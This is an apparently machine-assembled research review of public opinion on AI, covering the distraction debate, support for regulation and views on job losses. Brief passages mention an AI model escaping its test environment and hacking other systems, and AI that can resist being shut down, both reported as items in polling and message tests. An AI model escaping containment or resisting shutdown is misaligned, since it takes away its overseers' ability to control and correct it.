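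Expected effects on jobs and the economy seem to explain the differences best, followed by trust. The role of growth is largely untested. This ranking is tentative because comparing 25 or 30 countries can't separate causes that occur together. Singapore, for instance, is rich, and its people trust their government and expect AI to help the economy. Countries also influence each other. Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians read many of the same news stories, so they aren't four independent cases.

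Patterns between countries can be the opposite of patterns among individuals. Across Pew's 25 countries, those where more people had heard a lot about AI tended to be slightly more concerned (correlation 0.36). But within many of these countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely than others to be mainly excited, so the national figures alone are not good evidence that telling people about AI frightens them.

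Tracking one country over time avoids some of these problems, since its language and the way people answer surveys stay much the same. In 2024, 39% of Americans told Public First that AI would make society better and 34% that it would make it worse. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that by 2026 the figures were 31% and 40%, while Singaporeans and Indians remained positive. Long-standing differences in culture or wealth can't explain such a quick change. Falling trust among Democrats, fear for jobs and local fights over data centres could explain it, and they happened at about the same time.

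## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from inequality and other present harms?

Talk of catastrophe doesn't seem to make ordinary people take AI's present harms less seriously. In the main experiments on the question, headlines about AI threatening humanity did not consistently lower people's ratings of harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. It is much less clear whether such talk changes what legislators and funders work on.

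### Who makes the claim

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of AI wiping out humanity diverts attention and money from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today"; *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers it. The claim resurfaced after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that people in the industry have a poor record of prediction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI carries many real risks but thinks the constant focus on doom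 has made matters worse.

Some versions of this argument are specifically about inequality. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites two critics of the technology industry, Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, who say that stories of an AI takeover distract from the concentration of economic and computing power. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries, where disinformation and other present harms may matter more than a danger that mainly worries rich countries.

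According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), critics argue that talk of existential risk leaves less attention for present harms. They say it brings hype and investment, gives technology executives a dominant voice in policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

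Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about catastrophe. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might not help prevent people from losing control of AI.

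A few examples can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. The critics' suspicion of company motives also has a weakness, because companies don't all gain from the same story. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also argued that current problems deserved full attention.

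Much of this dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who thinks the focus on existential threats takes attention from more important things, also calls the danger "very unlikely and speculative". Whether people see time spent on the danger as wasted will depend on whether they agree with her about that. Surveys can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, but they can test whether people who hear more about it care less about other harms.

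### Testing the claim with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this question in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

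Three of the four groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in much the same tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures. The table shows the effect of reading the existential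 headlines, compared with reading none. A dagger marks results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
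| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones. The exception is the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly misses significance after the correction. The third study didn't reproduce this fall, and its 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so a small effect on perceived impact remains possible.

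These results count against the idea that frightening headlines quickly push other harms out of people's minds. They are weaker evidence about attention, because people can rate two risks equally high without having to choose between them. The first two studies also included a ranking and a petition, but the paper tests the distraction hypothesis with three ratings, none of which measures how worried people are. The headlines also strengthened beliefs about existential risk by only 0.28 points on a scale that spans four, or 7% of its length, so they had little chance to displace concern about other harms.

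Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, which is odd because human extinction would be worse than biased decisions. Perhaps their doubts about whether extinction would happen affected their answers about how bad it would be. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi describe include bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments provide little evidence about inequality in particular.

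*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

### Newspapers and legislators

Participants in the experiments read five headlines in one sitting. That can't reproduce years of news coverage, and it doesn't affect what a parliament debates or a foundation funds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for institutions, where some researchers argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

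News coverage offers some evidence. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 25% mentioned economic risks such as job losses, 14% privacy, 13% discrimination and 7% existential risk. Existential risk was slightly more common in right-leaning outlets (9%) than in left-leaning ones (7%). In a test on 1,060 summaries, the model put about 15% in a clearly wrong category, but the gap between economic and existential risks is probably too wide for such errors to reverse.

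So existential risk did not dominate the news in those years. But counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item, and it can't show how much more newspapers would have written about jobs if nobody had talked about extinction.

The balance is different where people from the technology industry do much of the talking, as on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed guests' statements about AI on the podcast from 2018 to March 2026 and identified 209 conclusions about existential risk and 120 about jobs. If such guests influence legislators more than newspapers do, legislators' priorities could shift towards existential risk even if the public's don't.

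The warnings of September 2026 would allow a better test. If talk of catastrophe crowds out other subjects, coverage of jobs and bias should have fallen in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Public worry about the environment and schools had grown by October, which doesn't suggest crowding out, but much of that growth may have come before the resignation.

### Do the same people hold both worries?

If worries compete, people who are very worried about one harm should tend to be less worried about others. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for such patterns in Pew's August 2024 survey of American adults, using 5,255 people's answers to nine questions. Six of the questions were about specific worries: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job loss.

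Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population contains a few hidden types of people, each with its own probability of giving each answer. The probability of a particular set of nine answers is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_9)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{9}P(y_j\mid k),$$

where $K$ is the number of types and $\pi_k$ is the share of people who belong to type $k$. A computer looks for the shares and probabilities that best fit the real answers, then works out which type each person most likely belongs to. Suppose there are two equally common types, and that on any question 80% of the first type and 20% of the second answer "extremely concerned". Someone who gives that answer twice belongs to the first type with a probability of

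$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}\approx0.94.$$

Rafe and colleagues settled on four types.

| Type | Share of adults | Usual answer about the six worries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No single answer, but often "not too" or "not at all" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |

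None of the types combines alarm about jobs with calm about everything else. People who are extremely concerned about one harm are usually extremely concerned about the others. On these six questions, the types look very much like steps on a scale from low to high concern, although Rafe and colleagues say they differ in kind, not just in degree.

Some of this may come from how people answer surveys. A respondent who likes strong answers will choose "extremely concerned" repeatedly. Answers to most pairs of questions also remained related even within a type, which shouldn't happen if the method's assumptions hold. The most alarmed type also saw driving in their communities as more dangerous and reported more road rage, so some people may worry more about everything. Either way, there is little sign that having one worry about AI makes people less likely to have another.

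But Pew's questions did not cover extinction or inequality. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) provides slightly more relevant evidence. In the survey it analyses, which also asked about European Union rules, people who feared that AI might become uncontrollable tended to be more concerned about misinformation too. The October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News asked about both inequality and extinction, but its totals (54% and 33%) don't show how many people were worried about both. In principle nobody was, though the overlap is surely larger than that. Still, the two groups are not exactly the same people, since concern about inequality and concern about superintelligence were associated with different traits in the Clearer Thinking study.

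### Which messages make people act?

Campaigners want to know which worries lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Because people had to choose between messages, this method measures priorities more directly than Hoes and Gilardi's ratings do.

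Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall. (According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in fact it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.) The weak result for inequality suggests that if people heard less about extinction, they might turn to jobs and children instead.

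Trippenbach and colleagues give several psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after well-publicised warnings, while news in August 2025 of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot brought a surge in searches for "AI suicide" and a rise in searches for "AI regulation".

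The psychological explanation is plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it directly for AI. The message test gives only relative scores, so even the winning message might persuade few people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, not a political matter. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its score. Mental health would have scored about average without its least popular message.

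Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously. They want campaigns to start with everyday harms because safety tests and independent audits introduced to address those harms could later help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that the effort could stall at small measures such as age limits for chatbots. In that case, attention to present harms would have distracted from catastrophe.

### Attention that everyday harms don't get

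Warnings of extinction do attract attention from powerful people. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk soon came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Trippenbach and colleagues call the statement the most successful effort of its kind at attracting public and media attention. Two months later, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. But agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and Trippenbach and colleagues found little sign of lasting public pressure afterwards.

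Campaigners may not have to choose between talking about present harms and talking about catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with people causing a catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would react, but the result suggests that familiar harms can make a distant danger easier to take seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues tested each theme separately, so their study couldn't detect such an effect.

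The reasons people disagree about extinction are also similar to the reasons they disagree about jobs. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break each podcast guest's argument into its premises, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other.

| Source of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% |
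| What is true now | 19% | 8% |
| What is desirable | 11% | 7% |

Most disagreements in both debates are about causes and predictions, and few are about values. The models may have missed some disagreements about values, since speakers often leave their values unstated. Guests on one podcast also don't represent the public. If the pattern holds more widely, new evidence could change minds in either debate without anyone having to care less about the other danger.

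Disagreements about inequality may be harder to settle with evidence alone. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman of OpenAI with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The two disagree about whether the gains will spread without government action, a question future data could help answer. But they also disagree about whether a change that helps people on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms.

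## What rules for AI do people want, and does worry explain it?

Large majorities of Americans want rules for AI, and most say they would accept slower development to get them. Support shrinks when people can say they aren't sure, or when they have to choose between rules and something else they value. Worried people tend to want stricter rules, but so many unworried people also want rules that worry can't fully explain the support.

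### Slow down, but don't stop

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the poll covered 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, and that 81% put safety before innovation.

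The question about standards mentions slower AI development as a drawback, but many respondents probably didn't see it as one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults taken in the same week by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Other pollsters get similar results, including 71% saying "too fast" in a YouGov poll for The Economist, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. People who think AI is developing too fast see a slowdown as a benefit. A question that mentioned a drawback they would feel, such as later access to new medicines, would be a harder test of their support.

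Quinnipiac University also asked what American AI companies should do, giving four options. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The other 23% chose another option or gave no answer. Earlier that month, CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Campaigners' polls seem to show much more support for stopping. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In September 2026, according to Common Dreams, a poll of over 1,300 likely voters found that more than two-thirds backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI until a new federal body had set safety rules, and ban AI that surpasses human thinking and can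 resist being shut down.

The gap most likely exists because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down rather than pause. People who prefer a slowdown may still say yes to a pause when a pollster offers no other option. For total support to reach 65%, about three-quarters of those who chose "slow down" would also have to accept a pause ($35/47\approx0.74$). So the polls may all be right, but the 30% is a better estimate of how many people would choose a pause over milder measures.

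Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China and 77% wanted to slow or stop development, so at least 46% wanted both ($69+77-100=46$). Claims Journal notes that the results don't show which goal people would put first. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which voters had to choose. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The appeal of the word "careful" may have raised support for the first option, though. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a similar result from a 2025 Axios Harris poll, in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that took longer.

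AP-NORC asked people to rate each priority separately instead of choosing between them. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, though 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

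Rules that place no burden on ordinary people are also very popular. In June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In the 2025 Ipsos AI Monitor, 79% of respondents across 30 countries agreed that products should have to disclose their use of AI.

### When people can say "not sure"

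In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50) asked people in all 50 American states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, with "not sure" as an option. Stanford HAI reprints the results.

| Group | Too far | Not far enough | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 27% | 41% | 33% |
| Aged 18–29 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| Aged 65 and over | 16% | 51% | 33% |
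| High school or less | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| College graduates | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Republicans | 28% | 40% | 33% |
| Democrats | 27% | 45% | 28% |

More people feared too little regulation than too much in every state, but the 41% who feared too little is less than half of Quinnipiac's 86%. The "not sure" option explains only part of the difference, because even among people who took a side, 60% thought regulation would not go far enough ($41/68\approx0.60$), 26 points below Quinnipiac's figure. CHIP50's question also mentioned that regulation can go too far, while Quinnipiac's question about standards did not.

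The two questions also measure slightly different things. CHIP50 asked what people expected the government to do. Someone who wants strict rules and trusts Congress to pass them might answer "not sure", and someone who wants light rules might still expect the government to do even less. The 41% therefore isn't an exact measure of how many Americans want more regulation.

In 2025, adults under 30 were almost evenly divided over whether they feared too much or too little regulation of AI, while people aged 65 and over feared too little by three to one. By September 2026, AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried than those over 60 about the speed of AI. The questions differ, but the contrast fits the sharp rise in young adults' concern over the same period.

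The trade-off in a question affects people's answers even more than whether they can say they are unsure. In an international survey that Ipsos conducted for Google, 58% thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% preferred to protect industries through regulation. The 81% of Americans who put safety before innovation were answering a different question, because Google's weighed medical progress against protecting industries and didn't mention safety. Neither result shows how people weigh innovation against regulation in general.

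### Testing one feature at a time

An ordinary poll that finds support for a law can't show which part people like. Someone who approves of the European Union's AI Act may like that it focuses on safety, that governments wrote it, or that it involves cooperation between countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, separated these preferences with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between made-up proposals with randomly varied features.

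They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries through online panels in December 2025. Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A short text about benefits and risks came before each set. Every proposal had three features:

- its aim, either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation
- who would develop it, either government authorities or technology firms
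- where it would apply, either nationally or internationally.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Because a computer combined the features at random, safety proposals came from governments as often as innovation proposals did, and were international as often. If people chose safety proposals more often, the aim itself must be the reason. For each feature, Lundgren and Tallberg calculated a marginal mean,

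$$\text{MM}_l=E[Y\mid X=l],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if a respondent chose the proposal and 0 if not, and $X=l$ means that the proposal had feature $l$. A feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%.

Proposals aimed at safety beat those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, or about 56% to 44%. This understates the preference a little, because the two proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time, and nobody could then express a preference about it. If $p$ is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

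$$0.43\times0.50+0.57\,p=0.56,$$

so $p$ is about 0.61. Roughly six in ten choices went to safety. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 81% in Quinnipiac's poll, even though the United States was among the countries with the strongest preference for safety.

The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. By the same calculation, people chose government in about 53% of the pairs where it was up against firms. This result also depended on how many proposals people had already seen. Compared with the first set, the gap in favour of government was 4.0 points wider in the second and 2.9 points wider in the third. If the average gap was 3 points, the gap in the first set was only about

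$$3-\frac{4.0+2.9}{3}=0.7$$

points. People may have come to prefer government as they thought about the subject, or as they grew tired and settled on a simple rule. Either way, few seem to have started with a firm view.

People's preference for safety was almost the same in the workplace, policing and warfare. In the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and firms, perhaps because employers already make most of the rules there. In policing and warfare, they preferred government. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's limits on AI are of little use if its enemies don't adopt them too.

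The table shows average agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and what people preferred in the experiment.

| Country | Agreement | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
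| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

China may rank first partly because Chinese respondents tend to give high ratings, since they also rated every kind of proposal more highly than people elsewhere did. The Indian result on safety is uncertain. Lundgren and Tallberg count it as a preference in their main text but report in their supplement that it narrowly misses statistical significance. The Indian sample also included so few people with little education that weighting made some of them count up to 17 times.

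Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that governments' policies are "systematically misaligned" with what citizens want. They compare the most popular combination (safety, government and international rules) to the EU's approach, and the least popular (innovation, firms and national rules) to that of the United States. The three gaps add up to a difference of about 18 points between the two combinations, 12 of which come from the choice of safety over innovation. The case that governments are out of step with the public is therefore fairly strong on the aim of regulation but weak on who should regulate.

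The experiment also can't show how many people would prefer no regulation, because both proposals in every pair were regulations. And many respondents paid little attention. About 39% failed a check that told them to tick two particular answers, and people chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, so coming first helped a proposal about as much as being aimed at safety did. The order was random, which keeps this effect from distorting the averages, and people who passed the check had only slightly stronger preferences. Still, many respondents probably chose quickly and without strong views.

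### Does worry drive support?

In the seven-country study, people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity agreed more strongly that it needs regulation. In the experiment, they also favoured safety over innovation by a wider margin, as did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly.

But support for regulation also rose with age, education, income and knowledge of AI. Sex, occupation, political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. Nor did trust in technology firms, which is surprising because people who trust these firms might be expected to see less need for rules. Perhaps people who like AI also want rules so that they can use it safely. In several other surveys, better-off and better-educated people are more hopeful about AI, so their support for regulation is unlikely to come from worry alone.

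Quinnipiac's poll also shows that many people want rules for AI without fearing for human survival. In the poll, 25% of respondents weren't concerned about human survival, and at most 14% of the sample did not support independent standards. So at least 11% of the sample supported the standards without being concerned, which is at least 44% of the unconcerned group ($11/25$). Some of them may have worried about misinformation or jobs instead.

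The experiment can't show whether worry causes support, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals but not people's worries. Respondents also rated AI's risks just before answering the question about regulation, and some may have tried to make their answers consistent.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* approaches the problem with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the answers that help to predict one another. The data come from telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. If $a_1$ to $a_n$ are one person's answers, the network calculates the probability of that combination as

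$$P(a_1\mid p_1)\times P(a_2\mid p_2)\times\cdots\times P(a_n\mid p_n),$$

where $p_1$ stands for the "parents" of the first answer, meaning the answers with arrows pointing directly to it, and so on. Once you know the parents, answers further back in the chain add nothing to the prediction. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey, and kept the arrows that appeared often enough.

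In the resulting network, one arrow runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to people's view of the EU rules, and another runs from that view to support for legal requirements on AI. The table gives the probabilities at each step.

| View of the EU rules | Among those with the strongest fear | Among those with the least fear | Support for legal requirements in each row |
|---|---|---|---|
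| Not strict enough | 48% | 17% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 35% | 55% | 92% |
| Too strict | 9% | 20% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 9% | 88% |

Fear makes a large difference to whether people find the rules too weak. To see how much it matters for wanting rules at all, multiply each share by the support in its row and add up the results. For the most fearful group,

$$0.48\times0.93+0.35\times0.92+0.09\times0.73+0.08\times0.88\approx0.91.$$

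The same calculation gives about 0.88 for the least fearful group. Support is only about 3 points higher among the most fearful, because nine in ten Germans wanted legal requirements. Worry seems to have much more effect on how strict people want the rules to be than on whether they want any.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* attributes 32.9% of the variance in support to views of the EU rules. That figure seems to describe variation in the model's predicted probabilities, not in people's actual answers. Calculated in the usual way from the published percentages, the share is only about

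$$\frac{0.0040}{0.90\times0.10}\approx0.045,$$

or 4.5%. Even the best predictor therefore says little about which individuals support regulation. Voting intention also had a small effect, with support at 94% among left-leaning voters and 88% among right-leaning ones.

The arrows don't prove that fear comes first. People might first decide that the EU rules are too weak, and that opinion could both frighten them and make them want legal requirements. Their answers would show the same pattern either way. The researchers also ruled out some arrows in advance, such as those from opinions about AI to age or voting intention, and they acknowledge that a single survey can't establish what causes what.

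General feelings about AI may explain both worry and the wish for stricter rules. Among Germans who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64% strongly feared losing control of AI, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. Views of the EU rules may reflect general feelings more than knowledge. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules before the survey, but 92% gave an opinion on them, so at least 69% judged rules they hadn't heard of.

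To find out whether worry makes people want regulation, researchers would have to randomly vary how worried people are and then ask them about rules. Unless such an experiment shows otherwise, the safest reading is that worried people want stricter rules, for whatever reason, and that most people want some rules whether or not they are worried.

### Do experts want different rules?

In Pew's 2024 surveys, AI experts were far more hopeful about AI than the American public but shared its worry about too little regulation. This is further evidence that people can want regulation without being gloomy about AI.

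Experts may still disagree with the public about how fast AI should be developed. In the London survey, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Many of them would presumably oppose the slowdown that most Americans favour.

Lundgren and Tallberg compared "elites", meaning 1,632 people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. This is only a rough substitute for a comparison with AI experts, since a dentist would count as elite. The elites' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger.

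Knowledge probably doesn't explain the elites' weaker preference for safety, because people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred safety about as much as everyone else. Nationality may explain more, because Indians and Chinese are probably overrepresented among the elites. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents in India and China also had the weakest preferences for safety, and those in China had the strongest preference for government. Comparing elites with everyone else within each country would show how much of the gap remains.

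### Who should make the rules?

Most Americans want rules for AI, but most also distrust the leaders of AI companies and doubt the government's ability to regulate it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023, but 57% of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement were confident.

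Americans trust neither party much more than the other to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI and 43% trusted the European Union. Trust in government is much higher in countries such as India and Singapore.

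Distrust of government doesn't seem to make people prefer self-regulation by companies. In the seven-country experiment, people who trusted their government less had a weaker preference for government rules, but even people who highly trusted technology companies slightly preferred government rules. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, American adults most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, with technology companies in fourth place.

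This may help explain why "independent" standards are so popular. The word appeals to people who distrust companies and people who distrust politicians. But an independent body needs money and legal powers, which usually come from a government or the industry. Some of the 86% might withdraw their support once they knew who was in charge.

On September 29, the day before Quinnipiac University published its results, Trump announced a deal in which technology executives agreed to voluntary measures instead of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal. The measures include third-party safety assessments, which offer some of the independence people say they want. But the deal relies on technology companies to keep their word, and three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run these companies. Voters may not punish anyone if the deal fails, since few rank AI among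 their most important issues.

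## What do people want done about lost jobs and unequal gains?

In 2026 polls, most Americans wanted AI companies to share their gains or pay for the jobs that AI eliminates. When one poll offered a choice between creating new jobs and giving people money, respondents preferred new jobs by three to one. Expecting AI to take jobs doesn't seem to make people much keener on redistribution in general, but it may make them keener on taxing or slowing AI.

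### Half the stock of AI companies

In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would make AI companies hand over half of their shares to "a fund owned by the American public". Verasight told a randomly chosen half of them only that "a Senator" had proposed the bill, and showed the other half Sanders' name. Support was 69% in the first group and 64% in the second. Even with Sanders' name attached, 48% of Republicans supported the bill.

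The five-point drop may be chance. Verasight's published margin of error is about 1.17 times what a simple random sample of the same size would have, so the margin on the difference is roughly

$$1.17\times1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.69\times0.31}{849}+\frac{0.64\times0.36}{841}}\approx0.053,$$

or 5.3 points.

The 69% is probably a generous estimate of support. Respondents couldn't say they were unsure, and only 21% were strongly in favour. The question also left out the usual objections. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, mentions property rights and the risk of discouraging investment.

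Calling the fund a sovereign wealth fund, as Schena (2026) and other commentators do, might have lowered support. In February 2025 RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters about a sovereign wealth fund "owned by the federal government", without mentioning AI. Napolitan News Service (2025) reports that 36% were in favour, 37% were against and 27% were unsure. Only 10% could correctly say what such a fund was before the pollster explained it. Leaving out the unsure raises support to 49%, still 20 points below Verasight's figure. The two questions differ in too many ways to say why support differed, but Verasight's question named "the American public" as the owner, which is more appealing than "the federal government", and made it clear that AI companies would pay.

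### Jobs before cash

Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests how well political videos raise support for Democrats, asked 6,594 Americans in March 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. The table summarises four questions from its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026).

| More popular option | Less popular option | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits: 58% | Give tech companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating jobs: 20% | 22% |
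| Limit profits from AI and make companies pay for the jobs it eliminates: 55% | Let companies profit as much as the market allows: 24% | 21% |
| Create good-paying jobs for workers who lose theirs: 54% | Give people money directly for their basic needs: 17% | 29% |
| Pay for a worker protection programme by taxing the companies that profit most from AI: 49% | Pay for it by taxing fortunes above $50 million: 27% | 25% |

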